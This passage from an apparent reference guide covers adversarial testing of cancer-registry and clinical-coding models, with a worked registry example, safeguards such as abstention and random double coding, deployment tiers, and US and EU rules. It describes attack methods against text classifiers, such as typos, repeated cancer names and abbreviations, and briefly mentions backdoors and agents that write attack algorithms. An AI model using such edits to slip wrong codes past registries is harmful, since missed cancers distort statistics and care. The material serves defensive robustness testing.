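Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, show why people should label the unaltered texts as well as the altered ones. They asked 378 people to label film and business reviews as positive or negative, after nine attack programs had altered some of the reviews. People gave the expected label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the edits accounted for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered reviews. The share of labels preserved ranged from 55.4% to 87.5%, depending on the program.

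A coding test can copy their design, in which each person saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, one at a time, and never two versions of the same text. Some disagreement between coders is normal even on a yes-or-no question. In the Kentucky audit, one reviewer called 247 of 600 reports reportable and the other 219, so they disagreed on at least 28.

A miss should count against the model only if the coders would still assign the original code. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses a similar rule to estimate what it calls the real attack success rate. If the coders reject an edit, the tester should ban it and repeat the search. Dropping the affected reports instead would make the model look more robust than it is, since a different edit might also have caused a miss.

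### A worked example

In this invented example, a registry wants to let a system discard non-reportable pathology reports without anyone reading them. The system has a spelling corrector and a model with a whole-word vocabulary, and it sends any report that scores below a threshold to a registrar.

The registry chooses three errors to test: missed breast cancers, because they are numerous; missed melanomas, because a patient may have only one report; and missed gum cancers, because the model's training data contain few of them. It draws 1,000 breast, 400 melanoma and 50 gum cancer reports from its 20 laboratories, each from a different patient. Coders approve 40 rewordings and any one-letter typo that leaves the word recognisable, with at most three edits per report. Before the test, the registry decides that the lower end of the 95% interval for worst-case recall must be at least 95% for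 each cancer.

The table gives the number of cancers missed, adding one attack at a time.

| Attacks so far | Breast (1,000) | Melanoma (400) | Gum (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Random edits | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| + black-box | 14 | 30 | 9 |
| + white-box | 17 | 34 | 10 |
| + fitted to the safeguards | 29 | 61 | 14 |

The attacks have turned 91 correct answers into misses. Two coders read the 91 altered reports, mixed with 91 unaltered ones from other patients, and disagree with the registry's label on 21 altered reports and four unaltered ones. In 18 of the 21, the cause is one approved edit, which deletes a repeated diagnosis. The edit is harmless in most reports, but in these 18 the remaining copy calls the cancer only "possible", and a possible cancer isn't reportable. The tester bans the edit and reruns the search, which finds another way to hide three of the 18 cancers. The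 other 15 no longer count as misses.

| Cancer | Recall, unaltered | Worst-case recall | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 99.7% | 97.6% (976 of 1,000) | 96.5–98.4% | Passes |
| Melanoma | 98.5% | 87.0% (348 of 400) | 83.3–89.9% | Fails |
| Gum | 92.0% | 74.0% (37 of 50) | 60.4–84.1% | Fails |

Gum cancer could not have passed. Even with no misses, 50 reports would have put the lower end of the interval at about 93%.

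The model misses most of these melanomas because some pathologists shorten "superficial spreading melanoma" to "SSM", which isn't in its vocabulary. A registrar understands the abbreviation, particularly beside a measurement of the tumour's thickness. The spelling corrector doesn't change it, whereas the attacks that relied on typos mostly failed because the corrector repaired them.

To estimate the effect on the registry's statistics, the tester applies one likely change to one laboratory's reports. Worst-case recall doesn't predict next year's count, because no laboratory will choose the most harmful edit for every report. In this example, the laboratory supplied 150 of the melanoma reports, all for superficial spreading melanoma. The system misses two of them when they use the full name and 33 when they use "SSM". The laboratory sends 500 such reports a year, so the system would miss about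 103 more melanomas a year after the change. In a registry that records 1,200 melanomas a year, incidence would seem to fall by almost 9%.

The tester also runs the attacks on 1,000 non-reportable reports, where false alarms rise from 90 to 130. The extra false alarms add reading but lose no cases. Flip accuracy is 96% on 100 pairs of reports, so the system isn't passing the breast test merely by calling everything cancer.

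The registry lets the system discard only breast biopsy reports. People still read all other reports, including the kinds that the test left out. The supplier adds laboratory abbreviations to the training data and submits a new version. The registry tests it on new reports with a new search, because the supplier could have fixed the old failures one by one without making the model more reliable.

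### How a test can give false reassurance

The breast result does not prove that the system will find 97.6% of breast cancers after any three edits, because the interval accounts for chance in the choice of reports but not for edits that nobody tried. Researchers have often overestimated how well a model resists attacks they didn't test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis found ineffective.

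A tester can prove what the worst case is if the list of permitted edits is short enough to test exhaustively. If the registry had permitted only the 40 rewordings, each report would have had at most 10,700 combinations of one, two or three of them. At 1,000 classifications a second, the tester could have tried every combination on all 1,450 reports in a little over four hours and found the exact worst case for those reports and rewordings. Typos make the number of combinations far too large for this.

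A vulnerable model most often passes an adversarial test because the attack was weak. Sometimes the attack software has bugs. According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), correcting such bugs in existing attack programs for language models raised their measured success by up to 28%. A safeguard can also stop an attack from working without making the model safer. Spelling correction, for example, can make it impossible to calculate the gradients that a white-box attack needs. The attack then fails, but the harmful edit still exists, and a black-box search might find it.

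A white-box attack that finds fewer misses than a black-box one is probably broken. Raising the limit on edits should never improve the model's results, because every smaller edit is still allowed, so an improvement also suggests a faulty attack. When Ghamizi and colleagues allowed larger changes to X-rays, the share of images on which the model still ranked the right disease first rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, and they suspected that their search had stopped too early. A tester can also check whether the attack finds a planted fault, for example in a model trained never to recognise "ca.".

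Edits that change the diagnosis make a model look worse than it is and also distort comparisons. An earlier paper reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for a rival program. Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same limits on edits and found that the rival searched better, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser limits. Two suppliers' attack success rates are comparable only if both used the same list of edits.

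A single average hides the most important results. Pooling the three cancers in the example gives a worst-case recall of 93.9%, which understates recall for breast cancer and greatly overstates it for gum cancer. The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six X-ray models of the same design, trained on different collections. A model trained on one American collection was the most robust when they counted only the top-ranked disease, but a model trained on three collections combined was the most robust when they compared the top three. Their tables omit the same scores for unattacked images, so a reader can't tell how much the attacks reduced accuracy.

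The supplier should not be the only one to test its model. It can choose easy records, mild edits and a short search, or train the model on the same attack it plans to report. Researchers with no commercial interest make similar choices for convenience. Of the 16 X-ray studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed, each used only one image collection, nine used only one network design, and only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. A registry can protect itself by keeping its test records and list of edits private until the supplier has finalized the release version, and by having someone other than the supplier run the attacks. The supplier still has to help with the white-box attack, and the report should state how many edited versions of the records the tester tried.

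### AI agents as auditors

Few registries employ anyone who can write these attacks, so an AI agent that could run the whole test would be useful. In the July 2026 study, two of the three agents completed every run. Eniolade argues that this means hospitals now have a practical way to do such audits, but the study's design supports a narrower conclusion.

The instructions covered four checks and included pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-plain language). Each agent had to write working code and combine the results. A run earned full marks if its figures were close enough to the study's stored answers. The study therefore tested whether agents can follow a detailed specification. The agents did not have to decide which errors matter, choose permitted edits or find a weakness nobody had described to them.

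The models were also much simpler than a coding model. They used either 30 measurements to predict whether a breast tumour was malignant, or eight facts, such as age and heart rate, to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die. None used a deep network, and Eniolade notes that the task would need changes before it could test one.

The combined score has problems of its own. It is a weighted sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

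score = 100 × (0.35 × resistance to a gradient attack + 0.25 × privacy of the training data + 0.20 × accuracy of the stated probabilities + 0.20 × distance from a change of answer)

A model that failed the gradient attack completely but did perfectly on the rest would score 65, enough for a "conditional" verdict rather than "not recommended". The weights come from a companion paper by the same author, which has not been independently peer reviewed.

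The best results are also hard to interpret. Two models scored a perfect 1.0 against the gradient attack, but their developers had trained them on examples of the same kind of attack. These models have no gradients, so the agent calculated gradients on a simpler stand-in model. Eniolade acknowledges that a perfect score could mean either that the model resists attack or that the stand-in's gradients were a poor guide for the attack. A weak attack leaves the same uncertainty in any test.

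The third agent, GPT-4o, completed 11 of its 18 runs. In one of the failed runs, it calculated all four parts correctly but added them up as 34.84 instead of 56.84. The study's stored answer revealed the mistake, but a hospital auditing its own model would not have one.

Carlini and colleagues set agents a harder task, breaking 75 defences for image models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences written as tidy teaching exercises but only 6 of the 51 in real research code. The best agent on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11. In 20 of the 51 cases, that agent never got the defended model running in a usable form, so an inattentive reader could have mistaken a software failure for a robust model. Both agents are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. The gap between exercises and real code is still a reason for caution about Eniolade's result, because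 Eniolade's tasks were closer to exercises.

Agents may improve the attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed the best existing ones on standard tests for language models. A coding model that passes this year could therefore fail next year even if it hasn't changed.

For now, a registry could reasonably use an agent to write and run the search. A person should then recalculate the totals, confirm that the agent's copy of the system gives the same codes as the real one, and test whether the agent finds a planted fault. Privacy may limit the choice of agent, because one that runs on an outside company's computers would have to receive patients' reports. Hands and colleagues name privacy rules and a shortage of suitable computers among the obstacles to any use of large language models in registries. People who know how to code clinical records, not the agent,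 should choose the errors, list the permitted edits and do the blinded reading.

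## What lowers the risk, and what it costs

Once a test exposes a weakness, a registry or hospital can change the text that reaches the model, retrain the model, or check its codes afterwards. Safeguards that take little effort mostly stop only the attacks their developers anticipated, and catching unforeseen errors takes people's time.

### Spelling correction and sturdier tokenisation

A spelling corrector replaces each unfamiliar word with the closest word in a dictionary before the text reaches the model. Developers can also change the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so that a misspelling still shares some tokens with the correct word. Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, describes text-preparation software, also used in Kentucky, that can build such tokenisers from a registry's own reports.

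Even a perfect spelling corrector could have prevented only about 50 errors in the letter-scrambling experiment in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*. It would not have prevented the roughly 930 extra errors caused by adding three copies of "breast", because that word was spelt correctly.

A corrector costs little to run, but someone has to keep its dictionary up to date. A new tokeniser costs more because the developer has to retrain the model. The model's reliability has to be tested again after either change, since changes in text processing alone made the Seattle model flag some reports it had earlier rejected.

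A spelling corrector can also introduce errors. The misspelling "breat" is one letter away from "breast", "breath" and "great". "Ilum" is one letter away from both "ileum", part of the small bowel, and "ilium", part of the hip bone, and tumours in these two places have different site codes. Misspellings are also a poor sign of tampering because, as Fatehi and colleagues point out, genuine clinical text is full of typing errors and incomplete sentences.

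### Removing words the model relies on too much

Fatehi and colleagues tested a different defence against their own attack. They removed the names of all 25 cancer types from the reports and trained a new network on what was left. They chose these words because the original network was biased towards them and because removing them hardly affected its overall accuracy.

| Micro F1 | Original network | Network with word filter |
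|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reports | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Three copies of "breast" at the end | 0.234 | 0.954 |
| Three copies of "breast" scattered at random | 0.719 | 0.954 |
| Every cancer name replaced with "breast" | 0.377 | 0.958 |
| Letters of three cancer names scrambled | 0.923 | 0.958 |

The filter caused about ten extra errors on the 1,272 unaltered reports. Macro F1 fell from 0.940 to 0.924, twice the drop in micro F1, so performance probably fell more on the rarer cancers.

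This is a good result against one attack, but it shows little about others, because the filter deletes the words that the attack adds. Once the filter has removed "breast breast breast", the network receives the original text, so the micro F1 scores for added words match the unattacked score to four decimal places. An attacker who knew about the filter could add "mammary" or "mastectomy" instead, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the network to resist those.

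A registry would also lose more information than this experiment did, because the network chose among only 25 cancer types, whereas the US registries' service distinguishes 70 sites, 324 subsites and 626 histologies. A short report that says "adenocarcinoma, lung" could describe a tumour in many organs if "lung" were removed. A filter that treated "bile duct" as two separate words would also turn "infiltrating duct carcinoma" into "infiltrating carcinoma", which has a different histology code.

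### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers alter some of the training records, keep the correct labels, and train the model on both versions. A common form minimises

total error = error on original records + λ × error on altered records

where λ sets how much the altered records count. In experiments on transformers outside clinical coding, training on a mixture of clean and altered text made the models more resistant to altered text.

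The most relevant study of coding is *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024), which trained a hospital coding model in three ways meant to make it more robust. The first penalised the model if small changes to its input would greatly change its error. The second added harmful noise to the numbers that represent the words. The third hid about 90% of the tokens and trained the model to give the same answer without them.

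The study, however, mainly measured the quality of the model's explanations. On 61 discharge summaries, it compared the words that an explanation method highlighted with the words that people had marked as evidence for each code. With one common method, the overlap had an F1 of 31.9% after ordinary training, 33.1% after training with the penalty and 33.4% after training with hidden words. Training with harmful noise, the only one of the three alternatives that uses adversarial examples, gave 31.4%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The main results include no accuracy figures for attacked records, so a registry can't use the study to judge whether adversarial training would prevent wrong codes.

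Generating the altered records takes a lot of computing time. Altering all of Kentucky's 1.38 million training reports would take roughly 9 to 18 months at the speed of Raja and Tuwani's attack on discharge summaries, using the same old processor. Newer hardware is faster and pathology reports are shorter, but a supplier would probably still alter only a sample. Coders would also have to approve the edits, or the model would learn wrong labels.

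Adversarial training fails mainly on kinds of edits that the training didn't include. A model trained on typos may still miss melanomas when a laboratory starts writing "SSM" for superficial spreading melanoma. Fatehi and colleagues note that a model can also overfit to its adversarial examples, and they expect the training to worsen an existing bias towards particular words. The bias may not worsen if the altered reports keep their correct labels. For example, training on reports that end in "breast" but are still labelled as lung cancer should reduce the weight the network gives that word.

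### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several models. The models can vote on a code, or the system can flag a report if any of them classifies it as cancer. The two classifiers in Newfoundland and Labrador worked this way, which roughly halved the number of missed cancers.

The two classifiers missed 48 and 54 of about 4,000 cancers, and both missed 24 of the same cancers. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 0.6 misses on average (48 × 54 / 4,000). Errors can overlap because some reports are hard for any model, and because models trained on the same records tend to learn the same shortcuts. An attack prepared on one model may therefore also work on another.

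Combining different kinds of systems should help more. In 2024 the National Cancer Institute planned to study an ensemble of its neural network and DeepPhe, the rule-based program. Pairing a language model with a conventional classifier would also give some protection against hidden instructions, because the classifier cannot carry them out.

Running several small classifiers takes little computing, but it adds more to the registrars' reading. If any model can flag a report, the registrars receive every model's false alarms, and if all the models must agree before the system assigns a code, more reports go to people.

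### Checks against other data and coding rules

A program can check each code against the patient's sex, age, drugs, test results and earlier records. If an attacker adds "prostate" to 100 reports, half of them about women, a check on sex would stop about 50 of the resulting codes. The attacker would also have to alter the structured data to get those codes through.

Other reports on the same tumour can serve the same purpose. Hanson describes a version of the US registries' model that reads all the reports in a case together, which makes it less likely to assign a breast cancer code to one odd report among several about lung cancer. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New algorithm classifies US cancer reports 18× faster than traditional methods* (2023), she credits this context with a "huge boost" in accuracy but gives no figure. The French rechecks of inconsistent or important death certificates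 changed about a third of the networks' codes, which also suggests that such checks are worthwhile.

Somebody has to write these rules and revise them when the code lists change. Strict rules also flag genuine but unusual cases, such as breast cancer in men.

The checks miss any wrong code that is plausible, such as breast cancer for a woman who has lung cancer. A report marked non-reportable has no tumour code to check, and a patient's only report can't be compared with others. Reading a patient's reports together can also spread an error, because an altered report may change the codes given to the others.

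### Abstention

In the simplest form of abstention, a person codes any record for which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted codes more accurate but lowers *coverage*, the share of records that the model codes without help.

In its list of AI systems, the US health department (HHS) calls the output of the registries' models a "relative confidence score" (*NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*). "Relative" is accurate because the scores are not true probabilities.

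#### Learning when to abstain

The US registries' model also learns to abstain during training. It has an extra output for "abstain" alongside the codes. Let a be the probability the model gives to abstaining, and let E be its usual error on the remaining codes, which is −ln of the share of the remaining probability on the right code. Training minimises

(1 − a) × E + α × ln(1 / (1 − a))

so abstaining reduces the usual error but incurs a penalty, whose size depends on α.

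Suppose α is 0.5. On a hard report, the model gives the right code 20% of the remaining probability, so E is 1.61. Raising a from zero to 0.5 lowers the total from 1.61 to 1.15. On an easy report, where the right code gets 95%, the same change raises the total from 0.05 to 0.37. The model therefore learns to abstain on the hard report and code the easy one. Hanson notes that an α close to zero can make the model abstain on everything.

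#### The US registries' service

Published figures for the automatic coding service show how its coverage has grown.

| Date | Registries | Share of reports coded automatically | Accuracy or threshold | Staff hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 13 | 17.5% | 97% confidence threshold | 46,000 |
| March 2024 | 19 | 23–27% | Over 98% accurate | About 14,000 |
| September 2024 | 22 | About 32% on one slide, 23–27% on another | Over 98% accurate | Not given |

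A brief search in October 2026 found no later coverage figure, so it is unclear whether the service reached the National Cancer Institute's goal of 50% by the end of 2024. The two estimates of hours saved must rest on different methods, because the estimated saving shrank while coverage and the number of registries grew. The lower estimate seems more plausible. It works out to just under four minutes for each of the roughly 230,000 reports that Hanson gives for the 23–27% figure.

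The other benefit is faster statistics. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research helps cut cancer pathology reporting time*, the time from diagnosis to processing the pathology report fell from 22 months to 14, and the next goal is two months. A registry that raises its threshold loses some of that speed.

#### What the accuracy gains leave out

Abstention can raise accuracy considerably, but people then have to read many reports that the model would have coded correctly. Yoon, Peluso and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports*, used a threshold of 0.9 on 29,206 reports. The model abstained on 14.8% of them, and micro F1 rose from 0.936 to 0.987. By these figures, the model would have made about 1,550 errors on the 4,314 deferred reports, so people would have to read nearly three reports for each error they corrected.

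Deferral helped less with rare diseases and left a larger share of their reports for people to read. The model deferred 10.8% of reports on lymphoid leukaemia, the most common type, but 55.5% of those in a much rarer group of blood disorders. For unspecified lymphomas, F1 was only 0.25 even on the reports the model accepted. It accepted one of the six reports on Kaposi sarcoma and coded it incorrectly. Yoon and colleagues call their threshold "entirely arbitrary" and say it should depend on how much registries can tolerate wrong codes.

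Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues (2025) used 60,471 reports from four registries in *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports*. Keeping only the 72.9% of reports on which the model was most confident raised recall from 0.894 to 0.969. They set the threshold at 0.955, beyond which improving recall further would have required deferring many more reports.

The higher recall applies only to the reports the model did not defer to people. Hanson's slides on the same work show that the model deferred 48% of the reports with metastases but only 18% of those without. A registry without staff to read the deferred reports would miss far more than 3% of its metastases.

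The model in this study was also sometimes confident when it shouldn't have been. Registrars had marked 2,226 reports as undetermined, and the model gave a confident answer on 690 of them. A second review of 66 of these found that 21 didn't contain enough information for any answer. The model was right on nearly all the others, so some reports that registrars had marked as undetermined did contain enough information.

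### How a confident error passes the threshold

Abstention works against errors that lower the model's confidence, but an attack can raise it. In this invented example, a model chooses between lung, breast and colon cancer, and the true diagnosis is lung cancer. The model turns its total for each code, z, into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over the three codes. The confidence threshold for assigning a code is 0.97.

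| Version of the report | Lung, z | Breast, z | Colon, z | Highest probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 0 | Lung, 0.98 | Coded correctly |
| Typo in the diagnosis | 2 | 1 | 0 | Lung, 0.67 | Sent to a person |
| "Breast breast breast" added | 5 | 10 | 0 | Breast, 0.99 | Coded wrongly |

The typo removes evidence for lung cancer, so the model's confidence is low. The added words supply strong evidence for breast cancer, so the model's confidence in the wrong code is higher than it was in the right one. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would send the original report to a person but still accept the altered one.

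A threshold chosen on ordinary records gives no guarantee under attack. In Yoon and colleagues' study, about 90% of the model's right answers scored above the threshold, but only 17% of its wrong ones did. If an attack pushed all the wrong answers above it, about 93% of the accepted codes would be right, a slightly lower share than with no threshold. A backdoor could have a similar effect, and so could a laboratory footer that names the laboratory's breast clinic.

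### Human review of flagged records

Human review only helps if there are enough people to do it. If each report takes just under four minutes, a registry that receives 100,000 reports a year and codes 25% automatically needs about 4,600 hours to review the rest. For reportability, Hanson explains that registries can choose among four versions of the model. Each registry can therefore match the workload to its staff, but versions that raise fewer false alarms generally miss more cancers.

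Reviewers can also accept suggested codes too readily. Yoon and colleagues caution that wrong suggestions may distract people and make their work worse. Edin and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model produced the code could persuade a coder to accept a wrong one. Neither study measured how often this happens. If reviewers in the childhood cancer example accepted one wrong suggestion in ten, about 155 of the 1,550 errors would remain after review.

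Some uses of the predictions could make coders more likely to miss the model's errors. One proposal at the NCI workshop was to use the model's predicted site to pick practice reports for new coders, so that each trainee could concentrate on the rules for one site. A trainee with a batch of probable breast cancers may be slow to notice the one that isn't. Hiding the model's suggestion until the coder has entered a code would avoid this, but the coder would lose some of the time the suggestion saves.

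Even perfect reviewers can't correct records they never receive. By its higher estimate, the US service codes roughly 270,000 reports automatically. At 98% accuracy, about 5,400 of those would contain an error, and a log of the reviewers' corrections would include none of them because they were all above the threshold. The log could even show fewer errors after an attack, because if the attack makes the model confident in a wrong code, that report no longer reaches the reviewers.

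### Random double coding

In random double coding, a person recodes a random sample of the records the model has coded, without seeing the model's answers. Errors the model made with high confidence are as likely to be selected as any others. The US workflow includes a 10% selection for quality control, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory confirms that registrars review some of the reports that meet the threshold. The service's public slides don't include results from these checks.

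Checking a 10% sample takes about 1,400 hours, a tenth of the estimated 14,000 that automatic coding saves. If a new template causes 30 confident errors, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one. With five errors, the chance is 41%. A reviewer who finds one error may not recognise a pattern, so the registry should group the errors by laboratory and wording.

Disagreement between human reviewers limits what the sample can show. The two reviewers in the Kentucky audit disagreed on at least 4.7% of reports. If a model is wrong on only 2% of records, many of its disagreements with a second coder may be the coder's mistakes, so a third person has to settle the disagreements.

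Double coding measures errors better than it prevents them, because a 10% sample leaves nine-tenths of the wrong codes uncorrected until someone traces the cause. It also misses reports that the software discarded as non-reportable, unless the registry samples those separately.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Abstention and random double coding are the best starting point for most registries, because neither requires guessing the attack in advance and they catch different errors. The other safeguards are worth adding where a test has found a weakness they address.

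| Safeguard | Failures it reduces | Failures it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction or a new tokeniser | Typos and scanning errors | Abbreviations, added words, ambiguous typos | Dictionary upkeep or retraining |
| Word filter | Added or swapped words on its list | Any misleading word not on the list | Lost information, especially on rare cancers |
| Adversarial training | Edits like those used in training | New kinds of edit | Computing time and coders' approval of edits |
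| Ensemble | Faults peculiar to one model | Faults the models share | More false alarms or more review |
| Checks against other data and rules | Codes that clash with sex, age or other records | Plausible wrong codes, discarded reports | Rule upkeep and false alarms |
| Abstention | Errors with low confidence | Confident errors, including many from backdoors | Human coding of every deferred record |
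| Human review of flagged records | Wrong suggestions that the reviewer notices | Wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts, unflagged errors | Just under four minutes a report |
| Random double coding | Confident errors common enough to reach the sample | Rare errors and those outside the sample | About a tenth of the time saved, for a 10% sample |

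## Deciding whether to deploy, and checking afterwards

After a model has been tested and given safeguards, a registry or hospital still has to decide what the model may do on its own. A model can be good enough for one use but not another, because a miss rate that is acceptable when a coder reads every record may be unacceptable when the software discards reports.

### Four tiers of use

The tiers below are this reference's proposal, not an official standard. Automatic coding and full automation also require the tests in the rows above them. The last row adds requirements to whichever of the other three applies.

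| Use | Minimum tests | Who sets the pass mark | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to a coder, who reads every record | Ordinary reliability test; planted wrong suggestions | Head of coding | Hide suggestions for the failing codes |
| Automatic coding of easy records | Adversarial test that looks for confident errors; silent trial | Quality manager, with users of the statistics | Raise the threshold, or send the failing codes or laboratories to people |
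| Full automation, including discarding reports | White-box attack; human reading of discarded reports; a tester independent of the supplier | The registry's or hospital's governing body, advised by a statistician | Go back to coding only easy records automatically |
| Codes that trigger care or payment | A test of that specific consequence, such as a missed alert or a higher bill | The clinician responsible for the patients, or the payer and an auditor | Refuse the automatic trigger, or have a person confirm each code |

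A tester can check whether human review works by giving coders wrong suggestions on 100 records and counting how many they accept. The tester then corrects the codes. If the coders accept 30, they catch only about 70% of such errors, and the model should have to pass the tests for automatic coding.

### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should follow from the number of lost cases that users of the data can tolerate. For ordinary records,

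highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable losses a year / (true cases a year × share of misses that no later step catches)

Suppose a registry receives 4,000 lung cancer cases a year, other documents reveal 80% of those the model misses, and the registry's users can tolerate losing ten cases a year. The highest acceptable miss rate is 10 / (4,000 × 0.2), or 1.25%. To show that the model stays within this limit, the test needs at least 240 lung cancer cases, even if the model misses none.

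The loss from a harmful change in wording also depends on how soon somebody notices it. In the earlier melanoma example, if a laboratory that sends 500 reports a year switched to "SSM", the registry would lose 103 cases over a year, but only about 17 if it noticed within two months. If the registry could tolerate ten lost melanomas, it could accept a 12-point fall in recall with two-month detection, but only a 2-point fall if detection took a year. A registry with slow monitoring therefore needs a stricter pass mark.

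The people who set the pass mark should do so before they see the results, and they should measure the human coders on the same records. A model that misses 1% of cancers is an improvement if the present process misses 2%. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to compare the expected benefit of any AI it calls high-impact with their existing process. Agencies must also have someone outside the development team review the assessment and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

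### From silent trial to routine use

In a silent trial, the model codes incoming records while people continue to code them as usual. The software stores the model's codes, but nobody acts on them and the coders can't see them. This tests the whole system, including the electronic feed, and shows how many records the model would send to people. The extra work is mostly settling disagreements between the model and the coders.

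The trial should last until every large laboratory has sent a useful number of cases. A laboratory that sends 20 cancer reports a month sends 60 in three months. If the model finds all 60, its true miss rate for that laboratory could still be almost 5%. The trial is also a poor test of attacks and rare templates, because few or none are likely to arrive while it runs.

In a staged release, the registry then lets the model act on a small part of the incoming reports, such as breast biopsies from five laboratories. People might recode half of its output at first, then a quarter, then 10%, as long as it keeps meeting the pass mark. Staff need a way to switch off automatic coding for one laboratory or one code without stopping the rest. OMB exempts small, short pilots from its minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. A pilot can still lose cancer cases if the model discards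 reports, so the silent trial should come first.

### Retesting after a change

OMB's definition of a "significant modification" works well as a rule for when to retest. It covers any update to the AI, or to the conditions of its use, that makes earlier evaluations misleading.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, threshold or instructions | The saved baseline records, then the adversarial test |
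| Revised code list or reporting rule | The ordinary test, on records whose correct code has changed |
| New laboratory, template or text-extraction software | A silent trial on the affected reports, and a search for harmful wordings in them |
| A larger role for the model | All the tests for its new tier |

The baseline should include both the original electronic messages and the text extracted from them. If the model's answers change on the messages but not on the saved text, the fault is in the extraction. Testers should compare the answers record by record, because an update that fixes 20 errors and introduces 20 new ones leaves the total score unchanged.

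Ding and colleagues warn that routine model updates can change the output without clear notice. Some changes are planned and frequent. Boulet and colleagues describe three successive training sets for the French death-certificate network between October 2024 and March 2025, each containing more of the year's human-coded certificates than the last. The French office also dropped one of its two translation networks for 2023, after a study found that it added very little for the computing and upkeep it required.

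### A permanent audit and alarms

The registry should continue the random double coding described among the safeguards for as long as the model is in use, and should also check a separate sample of discarded reports. Reading 250 discarded reports a month takes about four hours at a minute each. If a year of checks found no cancers, the registry would have the 3,000 readings it needs to rule out an average rate above 0.1% among discarded reports, but only 250 of those readings would cover a fault that started last month.

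Alarms on monthly counts, by laboratory and tumour site, can reveal sudden large faults but are slower to reveal moderate ones. The laboratory in the melanoma example normally contributes about 41 registered melanomas a month, with a standard deviation of 6.4 from chance alone. After the switch to "SSM" it contributes about 33. An alarm set three standard deviations below normal goes off at 21 or fewer, so it probably wouldn't detect the drop. Adding up the months works better, because the shortfall grows in proportion to time while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. The expected shortfall reaches three standard deviations after about five months, by which time the registry has lost 43 melanomas.

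To notice the change within two months, the registry would need a different signal. It could count the words in each laboratory's reports that are missing from the model's vocabulary. "SSM" would start to appear in about ten reports a week. For a model that splits words into fragments, the registry could instead look for words that the laboratory had not used before.

A registry with 20 laboratories and 70 tumour sites has 1,400 counts to watch, and a three-standard-deviation rule would raise roughly two false alarms a month. Alarms based on counts are also of little use for rare cancers, because a registry that expects two cases of a cancer a month will record none in about one month in seven by chance.

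Checks on single records complement the counts. For French deaths in 2023, fixed rules flagged 118 certificates on which the cause clashed with the person's age or sex, or the code could not be an underlying cause. Staff changed the underlying cause on 84% of them, so the rules were usually right but caught few errors. Ding and colleagues report that a German registry cut manual review by a factor of about 3.5 by using an autoencoder, a network that learns what ordinary records look like, to find unusual ones.

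### Repairing a fault

A registry can repair a fault quickly only if it has stored the text, scores and model version for every record, and still has a working copy of each version. The repair then has five steps:

1. Send new records of the affected kind to people.
2. List every stored record that the fault could have affected.
3. Recode the records that triggered care or payment, and tell the clinicians or payers concerned.
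4. Recode the rest with a corrected model, and have people check a random sample.
5. Keep the old codes in an archive, but remove them from the training data.

In the melanoma example, a search of five months of stored text for "SSM" would find about 210 reports, which a registrar could recode in two working days. Without the stored text, the registry would have to obtain and reread every report discarded in those months.

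Users of the statistics need to know which codes, places and dates the fault affected, whether the counts were too high or too low, and by how much. If recoding will take months, the registry can publish a corrected estimate with its margin of error. Researchers who hold individual records should receive a list of the changed codes, because a corrected total doesn't help them find the right patients.

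The French office's individual-level database includes a variable that shows how the office coded each certificate. Researchers can use it to check whether a trend persists after they remove the certificates that the networks coded.

### What the rules require in late 2026

#### Medical device law

In the United States, software that codes hospital records for billing is generally not a medical device. *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies* (2019), from FDA, the device regulator, interprets a 2016 law that removed some software from the definition, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility. eHealth Initiative's *FDA Continues Implementation of 21st Century Cures Health IT Software Provisions* quotes the law's wording, which includes claims and billing.

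A cancer registry isn't a health care facility, so that exclusion may not apply to it. Its software probably doesn't meet the definition of a device anyway, because a device is intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and counting cases is neither.

The answer could change for a code that triggers care. The law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). An automatic alert based on a bare code might not qualify. AI scribes are a less settled case. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA has treated some functions that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, but its view of the full range of such tools remains unclear.

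#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two main situations. One is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment, as many medical devices do. The other is when its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting health insurance prices and triaging emergency patients. Clinical coding and disease registration are not on that list, so a model that only produces statistics is probably not high-risk, but one whose codes are used to decide a person's benefits or insurance premium could be.

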